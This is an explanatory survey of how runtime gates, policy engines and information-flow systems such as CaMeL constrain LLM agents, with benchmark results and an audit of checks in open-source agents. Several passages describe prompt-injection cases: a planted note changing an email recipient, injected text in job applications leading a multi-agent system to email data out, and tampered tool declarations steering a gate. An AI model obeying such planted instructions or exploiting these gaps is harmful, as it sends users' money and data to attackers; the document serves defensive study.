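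Aegis wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries with "or" in a search condition, a pattern attackers also use. If errors were independent, an agent that makes 20 calls per task would have at least one harmless call blocked in about 21% of tasks. In practice, the number of false blocks might range from none to many, depending on how often the agent queries a database.

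Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks in the test, but Yuan and colleagues chose these attacks from known techniques. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, the result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 6%. The real rate could be much higher, because an attacker can read the published patterns and look for wording they don't cover. The patterns are guesses about which text is dangerous, unlike the cancellation rule, which code can apply exactly.

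### A limit that depends on earlier payments

Many business rules depend on what has already happened. Ray gives the example of a cap on the total an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. Let c be the cap, s the amount already sent to this recipient today and v the amount of the new request. The gate allows the transfer only if s + v ≤ c, and then adds v to s.

Suppose the cap is $1,000 and the assistant has already sent $700. It makes three more requests, one after another:

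| Request | Test | Decision | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 700 + 250 = 950 ≤ 1,000 | Allow | $950 |
| $100 | 950 + 100 = 1,050 > 1,000 | Block | $950 |
| $50 | 950 + 50 = 1,000 ≤ 1,000 | Allow | $1,000 |

The blocked request must leave the total unchanged. If the program added each amount before testing it, the blocked $100 would use up the remaining allowance, and the gate would wrongly block the $50.

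Simultaneous requests can defeat this check, as they could with the shop's refunds. If two requests for $250 arrive together, both checks read a total of $700 and pass, and the true total becomes $1,200. Each check may also save the new total as $950 ($700 + $250), omitting one payment from the record, so the program will later allow another $50.

To prevent this, the program has to check and update the total in one operation that no other request can interrupt. Most databases can do this with a single conditional command, which adds $250 only if the resulting total is at most $1,000 and reports whether it did so. The first request succeeds and brings the total to $950, so the second fails and leaves the total unchanged. Requests for different recipients have separate totals, so they don't have to wait for each other.

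The program should update the total before it sends the money. If it paid first and then crashed, the payment would be missing from the record. A crash after the update leaves $250 of the allowance reserved for a payment that may never have happened. The program can release this reservation only after the bank confirms that the payment failed, because the money may still be on its way if the bank hasn't answered.

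The gate also needs reliable definitions of "recipient" and "day". If it identifies recipients by name, the assistant can exceed the cap by paying the same person under two spellings. Ray's version takes the date from a trusted clock, because a model that could supply the date could count today's payment toward tomorrow's cap. Even with a correct clock, the cap permits $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after. If the company mainly wants to limit how much it can lose in a short time, it should cap the total over any 24 hours.

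Progent's conditions contain only constants and the arguments of the current call, so they cannot express this cap directly. A model could lower the permitted amount after each payment, but the cap would then depend on the model's arithmetic. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents a system with counters for rules about a whole session. A daily cap needs a counter shared by all of the day's sessions. Otherwise, the assistant could send another $1,000 by starting a new conversation.

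### Which rules a gate can enforce

The transfer cap is a safety property because once a payment takes the total above $1,000, nothing afterwards can undo the violation. More generally, a rule is a safety property if every sequence that breaks it reaches a point, after finitely many steps, from which no continuation can comply.

In 2000, Fred Schneider studied monitors that check each action as a program attempts it, have no information about future actions, and can only accept the action or stop the program. According to *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, such monitors can enforce exactly the safety properties.

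"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is a *liveness* property, which requires that something good eventually happens. It is not a safety property, because a missing confirmation may still come, so no finite record proves that the agent has broken the rule.

The edit automata of Ligatti and colleagues can enforce some rules of this kind because they can hold actions back. When the program tries to pay, the automaton queues the payment and lets the program continue as if the payment had been made. If a confirmation follows, the automaton releases both actions in order. If none follows, it never makes the payment, and the rule holds.

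This works only if the program can continue without the real effect of the payment. Suppose the confirmation has to include a transaction number that the bank issues only after it receives the payment. The automaton would then wait forever. Similarly, Ligatti and colleagues noted that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide not to send it. Many of an agent's tool calls are like this, because the model needs the result of one call to choose the next.

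Ray's Theorem 1 describes what remains possible when a gate must decide before each irreversible action. The gate knows which actions have already taken effect, the action that the agent proposes and a fixed set of facts that it can look up with certainty. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce a rule both soundly and transparently if and only if two conditions hold:

- The rule is a safety property that at least one sequence of actions satisfies.
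- The gate's memory and the available facts are enough to recognise whether the actions so far comply.

These conditions are sufficient. The gate tracks the history and blocks any action that would turn a compliant history into a violation. A compliant agent never proposes such an action, so the gate never interferes with it.

The rule must be a safety property. Otherwise, some sequence would break the rule even though the agent could still have complied after every step. Because the agent might still comply, transparency requires the gate to allow each step, and the gate would therefore allow the whole violating sequence.

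For the payment rule, the gate must allow or block "pay" before "confirm" can happen. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm, but blocking the payment interferes with agents that would have confirmed. Letting the gate replace one action with another does not enable it to enforce any more rules.

A company that wants confirmed payments can change the rule to "no payment before the customer confirms", which is a safety property. The airline's rule about cancellations has this form. If the confirmation has to come after the payment, the company could forbid a new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed, so that at most one payment lacks a confirmation at any time. A deadline, such as confirmation within ten minutes, would make a violation detectable at a definite moment, but the gate could not prevent the violation because it cannot delay the deadline or make the customer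 answer.

Xiao and colleagues' system monitors compliance with rules that require a response after some event. It treats each obligation as open until the session ends, then records a failure if the response never came. The company can then follow up on the recorded cases.

The condition about available facts excludes many rules that people care about. Code cannot look up with certainty whether an email contains personal data, so a gate for that rule has to rely on a judge, whose error rates Ray analyses separately. A monitor that watches one run also cannot, in general, enforce rules that compare several possible runs, such as a requirement that secret data not influence what an agent sends.

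### Tool descriptions that no longer match the tools

A gate can apply its rules perfectly and still allow the wrong action if those rules rest on a false assumption about what a tool does. For example, if developers changed a transfer tool to take amounts in dollars instead of cents, the gate would still treat a request for 25,000 as $250 and allow it, but the tool would send $25,000. A format check would not catch the error because the field would still contain a number.

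*ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) proposes storing an approved contract for each tool. The contract records the tool's name and version, the permissions and input format it requires, and whether the tool only reads data or can also change or destroy data. It also contains a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the tool's technical description, which changes if anyone edits that description. Before each call, the system runs ten checks of the request against the contract.

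Gupta tested the system on 45 artificial cases, 35 with faults and ten safe. It detected all 35 faults, of which it blocked 29, sent three for review and allowed three with a warning. It flagged none of the safe cases. Checking the input format alone detected only eight faults. Because Gupta created the cases to match the checks, the results confirm that the checks work as designed but are weak evidence of how many real changes they would catch.

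Some of the checks fail open when information is missing. If a contract requires confirmation, the system flags a request whose confirmation field is set to false, but not one that omits the field. The system also returns its decision in a reply with the usual success code, even when the decision is to block the call. A program that checks only the code would go ahead with the call.

The system compares fingerprints only when it starts. Gupta confirmed that editing a description while the system was running did not affect its decisions until a restart. The fingerprint also still matches if developers change the transfer tool from cents to dollars without updating its description. To catch this, the company would need to test the tool itself, for example by making a small transfer in a test account after each update and checking how much money moved.

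Descriptions can also be wrong because someone has tampered with them. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, studied a gate that hides dangerous tools from the model unless the task requires them. The gate uses each tool's declared effects to decide which tools a task requires. An attacker who can edit those declarations can make a dangerous tool look like the shortest way to finish the task. The gate will then offer that tool to the model, so the attacker doesn't need to persuade the model to do anything unusual.

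The ContractGuard defence accepts tool descriptions only from trusted signers, compares them with a protected copy and checks whether each tool's output matches its declared effects. The output check can detect a tool that behaves differently from its description, but only after the tool has run. It can keep a false result from influencing later decisions, but it cannot recover money the tool has already sent.

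### Verifying the policy engine

The policy engine, the program that interprets the rules, can also contain bugs. It may ignore a rule under some combination of conditions, or update its records after refusing a request. To prevent such errors, Anderson required a reference monitor to be small enough to analyse completely. Modern tools can check some of that analysis automatically.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy engine written in Lean 4, a language for writing programs and proving statements about them. A small core program checks every step of each proof. The researchers proved that the order of the rules never affects the result, that requests cannot bypass rules marked as required, and that a refused action leaves the engine's records unchanged. An engine with the last property could not count the blocked $100 towards the transfer cap.

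Users can also state their own invariant and prove that their rules guarantee it, for example that an agent never gets network access after reading a sensitive file. The proof covers every possible sequence of actions in the engine's model, including those nobody thought to test.

Tether controls agents that use a command line, where a command's effects are hard to predict from its text. It therefore runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system, holds back any network requests and records what the command does. If the rules permit everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent and sends the requests. Otherwise, it discards them. Tether works much like an edit automaton, which is possible because file changes, unlike payments, can be delayed.

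In tests on two sets of recorded coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack it could model and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The attack result excludes attacks that acted through databases or background programs, which Tether cannot follow in detail, and attacks that broke no rule about files, networks or privileges. Tether can be set to block all attacks through databases or background programs, but it then also blocks legitimate database work.

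The proofs apply to the engine and its rules. They assume that the operating system works, that the temporary copy isolates the command, and that Tether correctly translates the recorded activity into the actions its rules mention. The last assumption is the least certain, because the researchers tested the translation with many generated inputs but did not prove it correct.

A proved engine may also be too slow for a busy service. According to Sistla and colleagues, Cedar's developers therefore keep a version in Lean alongside a faster one in another language, and compare their answers on many requests. If the two disagree, at least one has a bug. Agreement is good evidence that the versions match, but not a proof, since they may differ on a request that nobody tried.

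A proof that the engine works correctly cannot show that the airline's rules express the policy it intended. If the translation leaves out the exception for flights the airline cancelled, a verified engine will refuse customers on those flights every time. The airline can reduce this risk by having its staff write test cases with known answers, including the exceptions, and running them against the rules whenever the policy or a tool changes.

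## CaMeL and checks on where data came from

The airline's guards check facts such as dates and ticket types. Other rules concern where a value came from. When an assistant sends a file, for example, the recipient's address should come from the user, not from an email the assistant has read. A gate that checks only the finished request can't enforce this rule, because an address looks the same whoever supplied it.

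To enforce such a rule, a program has to label each value with its source and keep the label correct as the agent copies, combines and rewrites values. Computer scientists have studied this technique, called information-flow tracking, since the 1970s. It works poorly on an ordinary agent because the model receives the user's request and the email as one text, and anything it writes afterwards may depend on either. To be safe, the program would have to label all the model's later output as untrusted.

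Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL avoids this problem by never showing untrusted text to the model that chooses the actions.

### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL extends the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an assistant's work between two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, follows one request through the system: "Can you send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting?" The user adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and identify the document he wanted.

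1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes or any other file. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The first line finds the notes and stores them in a variable, whose contents the privileged model never sees.
3. The program needs the document's name and Bob's address, so the interpreter passes the notes to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return values, such as a piece of text in the form of an email address.
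4. The program fetches the document by its name.
5. Before the program sends the document, the interpreter runs a policy function, which examines the call and allows or denies it.

The policy function can use two tags that the interpreter attaches to every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, one tag records the value's sources and the other records who may read it. If the program computes a value v from x₁, …, xₙ, then v inherits all their sources:

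S(v) = S(x₁) ∪ … ∪ S(xₙ)

In Willison's example, the tags would look roughly like this:

| Value | How the program obtains it | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| notes | Search tool | Notes file |
| name | Quarantined model, from notes | Notes file |
| address | Quarantined model, from notes | Notes file |
| document | File tool, using name | Online drive, notes file |

An attacker might add a line to the notes telling any assistant to delete the user's files. The quarantined model may read the line, but it has no tools, and the program contains no step that deletes anything.

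A subtler attacker writes that Bob's address has changed and gives a different one. The quarantined model may then return the attacker's address, and the program will carry out the steps the user wanted but with the wrong recipient. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that Willison's original design had no defence against this. CaMeL's policy function can catch it, because the sources of the address include the notes file. The attacker might also change the document's name, so that Bob receives a salary list. The policy can check whether Bob is allowed to read that document.

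The source check is exact, but it does not test whether the address is Bob's. If the policy accepts only addresses the user supplied, it will block this request even when nobody has tampered with the notes. The policy could also accept addresses the user has approved before, and escalate any others to the user.

### Results on AgentDojo

Ray tested judges on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals, which come from four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, Slack and a travel agency. Each test pairs a task with an attacker's goal from the same setting, which gives 40 × 14 + 16 × 9 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 = 949 pairs. Researchers usually report how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

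In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared defences for an agent running on GPT-4o. They took CaMeL's figures from its published results, which they could not fully reproduce, so the figures being compared come from different experiments.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
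| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's security measures lowered the task completion rate by about 29 percentage points when there was no attack. Under attack, CaMeL completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent, which often followed the planted instructions instead of doing its assigned task.

The sanitizer is Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own defence, a language model that removes suspicious instructions from whatever a tool returns. Like CaMeL, it stopped every attack, and it completed more tasks. But the team concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak, a caveat that also applies to CaMeL's result. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran the 949 pairs on a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, and they warned against taking this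 as evidence of general robustness. The better reason to trust CaMeL is that its security argument, unlike the verdicts of a judge such as the sanitizer, does not depend on the attacker's wording.

The policy functions seem to account for much of the drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks three times each. In runs without attacks, turning the policies on reduced the number of completed attempts from 32 to 18 out of 48 with GPT-5.2, and from 34 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5. CaMeL is a rival to their own system, and some of their attacked runs did not finish, but the drop without attacks is large for both models. Some of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and make a payment based on it, which a strict policy forbids.

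In the same experiment, few attacks succeeded even without the policies. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 banking pairs, the attack needed a tool call that a program written for the user's task would not contain. In the other 47 pairs, only three of 141 attacks on MiMo-v2.5 succeeded without policies, and none succeeded on GPT-5.2. A bank might still want the policies, because these attackers used prepared text and did not study how CaMeL passes data between steps.

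A program written in advance can also let untrusted data control which tool runs. In one banking task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions. In some runs with the policies off, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. An attacker who could edit the file could therefore choose the tool. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) states that the guarantee holds only if the quarantined model does not control which steps run, a condition this program broke.

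CaMeL also uses more tokens than an ordinary agent. The privileged model has to write code for results it has not seen, so every tool description must include the full format of the tool's output. Extracting a value takes a call to the second model, and if the program fails, the privileged model has to write a new one. A policy may reject the last step of a long program, after the agent has used tokens on all the earlier steps.

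CaMeL appears to reduce task completion less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. Giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL, without policies, reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

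### The limits its authors state

Debenedetti and colleagues do not claim to have solved prompt injection. In the passage Willison quotes, they write that users must specify and maintain security policies, and that repeated approval requests tire people out. Willison shares the concern and says he struggles with such policies himself, even after two decades of work on application security.

Two injections in their own tests counted as successful. According to Garby and colleagues, one was in a travel task, where the agent quoted hotel reviews and the benchmark wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack. In the other, more serious case, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a document, and the attacker had changed the document. Debenedetti and colleagues place this case outside the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop. This is reasonable, because a user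 who agrees to pay whoever is named in a document also lets anyone who can edit the document choose who gets paid. But people often delegate this way, for example when they ask an assistant to pay the invoices in a folder.

The CaMeL paper also gave no formal proof that the tracking was correct, and called such work a "crucial direction". Garby and colleagues then found gaps in the tracking. CaMeL tags a variable when a program changes it, but a variable that stays unchanged can also reveal a secret, and CaMeL did not tag it. The loop that has the privileged model retry after an error also ran outside the tracked part of the system.

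### Successors

Garby and colleagues created LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, with an interpreter that tracks every value. They proved that it satisfies a form of *noninterference*: changing the secret inputs does not change what an outsider can observe, except that it may prevent the program from finishing. A computer has checked the proof, which covers the interpreter that calls the model.

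The Randori agent first practises on artificial data, so that errors caused by real data cannot influence the code it writes. The code can mark an untrusted value as acceptable with an explicit statement that a reviewer can find. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking attempts, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both against the task in which the payee is named in a document. Removing the agent's ability to accept untrusted values blocked that attack, but reduced completed attempts from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

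CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if each of them runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. A database agent retrieved the applications, which contained a planted instruction to email them to an outside address. Both agents treated the text as untrusted data, but the coordinator included the summary in its message to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step to email the data.

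Their system, multi-CaMeL, splits each message that one agent sends another into a trusted instruction and a separate set of values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In their tests on the multi-agent AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without a defence, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The difference between 0.2% and zero is small, but an attacker who knows about the gap that separate CaMeLs leave can use it, as the demonstration with Julie's summary shows.

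CaMeL's program is complete before the first tool call, so software can also check the whole plan in advance. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the program into a finite set of states and the possible steps between them. Software called a model checker then examines every path through these states to see whether any breaks a rule. If one does, the privileged model receives that path and can repair the program before execution uses any tokens.

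This lets CaMeLoT check some liveness properties, which a gate that decides one call at a time cannot enforce. One such property is that a security assistant eventually closes every incident ticket it opens. The check establishes that every path through the plan includes a step to close the ticket, but that step may still fail when the program runs. CaMeLoT also assumes a loop may run any number of times, so it can reject some safe plans.

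Another group of successors moves the checks into the programming language. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python, whose flexible treatment of data types and errors makes programs hard to analyse in advance. In TACIT, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the agent writes Scala 3 code. Before the code runs, the compiler checks that confidential data cannot reach an operation such as printing or sending. The agent can use the full Scala 3 language, whereas CaMeL's Python does not let it define its own functions.

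Microsoft's Fides, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. It completed a wide range of AgentDojo tasks with a modest loss. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that Fides was available as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Fides tracks secret values that an agent copies into its output, but not secrets that only influence which action the agent takes.

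### A leak that no single run shows

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large class of checkers cannot catch this kind of influence. In its example, a user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share when the user is free or busy. The assistant can also see why the user is busy, but it is not allowed to reveal the reason.

Suppose slots 10 and 11 are free and another slot is busy. In one run, the busy slot contains an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In a second run, the only change is that the busy slot contains a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offers are permitted and name a free slot, but the choice depends on why the user is busy, so a colleague who noticed the pattern could work out when the user had an interview.

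The rule that the assistant broke is a *hyperproperty*. An ordinary property classifies single runs as compliant or not, so it amounts to a set of permitted runs. A hyperproperty classifies sets of runs, so whether a system complies depends on all the runs it could produce. Noninterference is a hyperproperty too. For the calendar, the rule is that for any two runs t and t′ of the assistant,

if L(t) = L(t′) and D(t) = D(t′), then O(t) = O(t′).

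L is the request and any other permitted input, D is the part of the calendar that the assistant may reveal (which slots are free), and O is what it discloses (the slots it offers). The two runs above have the same L and D but different O.

A checker that looks at only one run at a time cannot detect these leaks without risking false alarms. Suppose an assistant can produce just one run, t. The only pair to compare is t with itself, and O(t) = O(t), so this assistant obeys the rule, and flagging t would be a false alarm. The same argument applies to every possible run, including the one that offers slot 11 on the day of the interview. A checker that never raises a false alarm can therefore never flag any run. Better models do not help, because the proof holds however the checker decides.

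The result holds only if the checker must never raise a false alarm, and a company might accept a few. But a single run gives a checker little evidence. If it blocks slot 11 whenever the calendar contains an interview, it will also block an assistant that always offers the latest free slot. Schneider's theorem already implied that monitors which only watch a run and stop it cannot enforce rules of this kind. Pandey and colleagues say that their ingredients are classical and that their contribution is applying them to agents' permissions.

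They also tested nine language models as judges on ten versions of the calendar example, with three trials of each. When the models judged each action separately, eight never blocked the leak. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in three of 30 trials, but it also did so in one of 30 trials where nothing leaked. All nine always blocked the obvious violation of forwarding data to an outsider. When the same models saw both runs together, eight detected the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17.

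The first result had to come out roughly as it did, since a model cannot compare an offer with one it has not seen. The second is more informative because it shows that most current models can make the comparison when given a suitable pair. In real use, finding such a pair is a large part of the task. The published results don't include a false alarm rate for the paired test.

### Violations that build up within one run

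Permitted steps can also add up to a violation within a single run, and a checker can catch this if it keeps a record of earlier steps. Pandey and colleagues gave an agent running on Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. Each disclosure was permitted individually, but the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task made no clear difference, with 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total, like the gate for the transfer cap, prevented all violations and blocked none of 60 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

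Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, built a more general guard that keeps track of earlier steps. In their example, a user lets an assistant look for free slots in a calendar. The assistant then searches the user's emails for context and messages a colleague about rescheduling. Separate checks on each call would pass, because the assistant has standing access to all these tools. Their guard, RAC, allows a call only if the user's original permission or an accepted earlier step supports it. RAC therefore blocks the email search, and the assistant never reaches the message.

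On a test set the researchers built, RAC blocked all 1,008 workflows that went beyond the user's permission, while the best simpler method missed 509. On plans written by a language model, RAC caught 92.8% of violations, compared with 68.8% for the best simpler method. RAC refuses any call that depends on more than one earlier step, which could be a serious obstacle for an agent that must combine a calendar with a list of contacts. It also examines one run at a time, so it could not detect the leak about the interview without raising false alarms.

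The same is true of the six safeguards that Pandey and colleagues surveyed. The researchers divided violations into eight classes and judged which classes each safeguard could cover at best, based on its published design and without running the software.

| Safeguard | What it examines | Classes covered, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each tool call | Current action, shown to a person | 0 |
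| Task Shield | Whether the action fits the user's task | 1 |
| RTBAS | Labels on data and what depends on it | 3 |
| CaMeL | Flow of data and control, permissions | 5 |
| Fides | Labels for trust and secrecy | 7 |
| SafeFlow | Labels and sources | 7 |

None of the six covers the calendar leak's class, because none compares one run with another. Human approval scores zero because a safeguard gets credit only for what its design records. That seems harsh, since an attentive person would notice some violations. The counts depend on how the researchers drew up the eight classes, so Fides covering seven of them does not mean that it would stop seven-eighths of real violations.

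### Comparing runs or accepting false alarms

To detect such leaks, a company can accept false alarms, audit the agent in advance, or compare runs while the agent is working.

A system that accepts false alarms treats everything the assistant does after reading a secret as possibly influenced by it. LLMbda's interpreter does this, so it can guarantee noninterference while observing only one run. In the calendar example, it would have to block every offer the assistant made after reading the reasons, including the harmless ones, or send each offer to the user for approval.

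An auditor can give the assistant many pairs of calendars that differ only in the confidential reason and compare the slots it offers. Pandey and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no leak in 80 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. Their first analysis had reported a leak, but when they read the replies, they found that the assistant had offered the same slots each time and that their software had reacted to a difference in wording. So an auditor has to define precisely which differences count as disclosure. The result applies only to the model tested, so the company would have to repeat the audit after every update.

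Comparing runs during use requires a second run for every request, which roughly doubles the computation. The program also has to simulate any tool with lasting effects, or the colleague will receive two invitations. An assistant that picks between two free slots at random will make different offers in half of all pairs of runs without leaking anything, so the program needs many runs to tell a leak from chance. If an interview raises the chance of offering slot 11 from 50% to 60%, detecting the difference 80% of the time at the usual significance level takes almost 400 runs with each calendar. That is feasible for an auditor but not for a program that has to answer a colleague within seconds.

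The company can also prevent the leak, rather than detect it, by generating the offer only from permitted information. If the calendar tool returns only "free" or "busy", the reason cannot influence the offer, and nobody has to compare anything. This is a capability limit, like Replit's separate databases. The drawback is that the assistant can no longer use the reasons to help the user, for example by leaving a gap after a difficult interview.

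## How forty open-source agents check their model calls

The gates described so far come mostly from researchers and companies that set out to build gates. Weng and colleagues examined ordinary agents, whose developers add checks while building something else. In 40 popular open-source systems totaling 13.4 million lines of code, they found 496 call sites, the places where a program sends text to a model and uses the reply. For each site, they compared the checks the program makes with the checks it needs.

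### Working out what a call needs

Someone who has just read a program's code will tend to think of the checks it contains and overlook the ones it lacks. Weng and colleagues guarded against this by dividing the work among several language models, each of which received only part of the material:

1. The process starts with a description of each job that a call does, which avoids naming functions or products. Some calls do more than one job, so the 496 sites gave 579 descriptions.
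2. A model that receives only the description lists the ways the job could fail, such as a malformed reply or a harmful action, and proposes constraints to prevent them. A constraint stays on the list only if a concrete failure could happen without it, it rejects no legitimate behaviour, and the other constraints don't already imply it.
3. Another model receives only the source code. It lists every constraint that the program enforces around the call or states in the prompt.
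4. A last model compares the two lists and gives each needed constraint a verdict.

The lists contained 2,699 needed constraints and 5,017 implemented ones. The table shows how often each verdict occurred and gives an example of each, using the shop's rule r + a ≤ p.

| Verdict | Example | Share of needed constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The program tests the rule before every refund | 37% |
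| Partial | It tests card refunds but not store credit | 39% |
| Missing | Nothing tests or states the rule | 15% |
| Conflicting | If the price is unavailable, the program pays anyway | 5% |
| Misplaced | Only the prompt states the rule | 4% |

Three of the paper's authors checked the models' work. Two judged each item independently, and the third settled their 604 disagreements. They made 17,428 judgments, covering every item in most steps and a random sample in the two largest.

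### What the programs do with the replies

The 496 call sites produce 917 outputs, because one call can produce several, such as a report and a tool request. Of these outputs, 437 (48%) run as code or steer the program, for example by selecting the next tool or determining whether an action is allowed. The rest become answers, stored data or text for another model.

In 73% of the 437 cases, only the program or another model uses the output, so nobody sees it before it takes effect. In four in ten cases, the output is free text, which is harder to check than a choice from a list. When a reply names a file, Aider, a coding assistant, adds that file to the conversation.

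The 48% excludes outputs that reach a decision indirectly, through a chain in which each model passes text to the next. Including them raises the share to 54%. Six systems have such chains, and the one in STORM, which writes articles, has up to 12 steps. An instruction injected early in a chain could therefore affect a decision several calls later.

The share depends more on a system's design than on its field. Among software engineering agents, it ranges from 0% to 100%.

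### Rules in code and rules in the prompt

The programs enforce 78% of their constraints, mostly by testing values and occasionally by giving the model no way to break a rule. The other 1,100 are stated only in prompts.

Nearly all of those 1,100 belong to what Weng and colleagues call the prompt phase, which covers how a program words and assembles its request. Of the 1,617 constraints in this phase, 67% are only requests to the model. For the rest, the program itself takes some action, such as marking where untrusted text begins and ends or asking the provider to use constrained decoding.

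Some requests can only be made in the prompt, since code can't test whether a model has reasoned carefully. But 268 of the prompt-only constraints, in 27 systems, concern the form of a reply, which code can always test. TradingAgents, a system that imitates a trading firm, tells its market analyst to choose at most eight indicators and use their exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

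*From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) compares prompt instructions with checks in code, using an assistant that writes briefings on Korean companies for investors. The assistant must not recommend investments or reveal its internal records. With the same model throughout, violations of both rules reached the reader when the assistant relied on prompt instructions alone, while checks in code blocked them all. A separate guardrail also prevented the violations, but it refused so often that only 88 of 120 answers remained useful, compared with all 120 for the built-in checks. Ahn and Kim tested only one small system, which they had developed themselves.

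Most of the constraints that Weng and colleagues found in code that runs after a model call either extract or clean the usable part of the reply (557) or handle errors (479). Only 114 test whether a value belongs to a permitted list or range. This is understandable, because a reply that doesn't parse stops the program while its developer is watching, but an action outside the permitted list may cause no visible trouble for months.

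In 18 of the 23 systems where Weng and colleagues could compare them, calls that steer the program had no stronger protection than calls that only produce text.

### Many checks, few complete sets

At 82% of the call sites, code checks something both before and after the call, but 63% of the needed constraints have a gap. Only 26 of the 492 sites with needed constraints (5.3%) meet all of them, and the median site meets a third of them.

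These figures are compatible because a site counts toward the 82% if it has one check before the call and one after it, whatever those checks test. The shop's call site counts if the shop confirms the customer's login before the call and checks afterward that the amount is a number. But the site can't count toward the 5.3% unless something tests r + a ≤ p.

The 78% is a share of the constraints developers wrote, so constraints they never thought of do not lower it. The programs contain nearly twice as many constraints as the list of needed ones, but many concern other matters, such as whether a feature is switched on.

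The 5.3% is also a strict measure. The median job needs four constraints. If a program met each one independently 37% of the time, it would meet all four in about 2% of cases. Even at 90% each, it would do so only about two-thirds of the time. The 63% is therefore a better guide to the typical state of these programs.

The gap rate is highest after the call, at 72%, compared with 62% before it and 47% in the prompt phase, even though 97% of the constraints that programs apply after a call are in code. According to Weng and colleagues, this code tends to check whether a reply parses, but it also needs to check what the reply means, such as whether the proposed action is one the program offered.

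Capability limits are the least common kind of protection. The programs had one for 25% of the jobs that called for it. They had only a code check for another 40%, and only an instruction in the prompt for 8%.

### Ten recurring gaps

Weng and colleagues sorted the 1,697 gaps by cause, and ten patterns covered all but 12 of them.

| Phase | Pattern | What goes wrong | Gaps | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
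| Before the call | Unchecked inputs | The program calls the model without checking what it sends | 330 | 34 |
| Before the call | Over-broad authority | The model has more tools than the job needs | 90 | 27 |
| In the request | Underspecified prompt | The prompt leaves part of the task unstated | 242 | 32 |
| In the request | Faulty assembly | The program damages the input or fails to mark off untrusted text | 93 | 27 |
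| After the call | Unchecked content | The program accepts a reply without testing its substance | 253 | 34 |
| After the call | Partial format check | The program tests only part of the required form | 249 | 32 |
| After the call | Fail-open handling | An invalid reply leads to a default instead of a rejection | 146 | 30 |
| After the call | Unvalidated action | The program runs an action without testing whether it was on offer | 138 | 28 |
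| After the call | Prompt-only check | The program requests something that it should test | 43 | 12 |
| Across paths | Path-dependent check | The check covers only the main route | 101 | 28 |

The remedy before a model call is often to limit what the model is given. The planning component of OpenManus, a general-purpose agent, has a tool that can create and delete plans. If the component only needs to create plans, removing the delete function would prevent one possible error without adding a check.

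Gaps in the request are harder to judge, because even a better prompt doesn't guarantee how the model will behave. Marking off untrusted text may help a model tell data from instructions, but it doesn't force the model to treat them differently.

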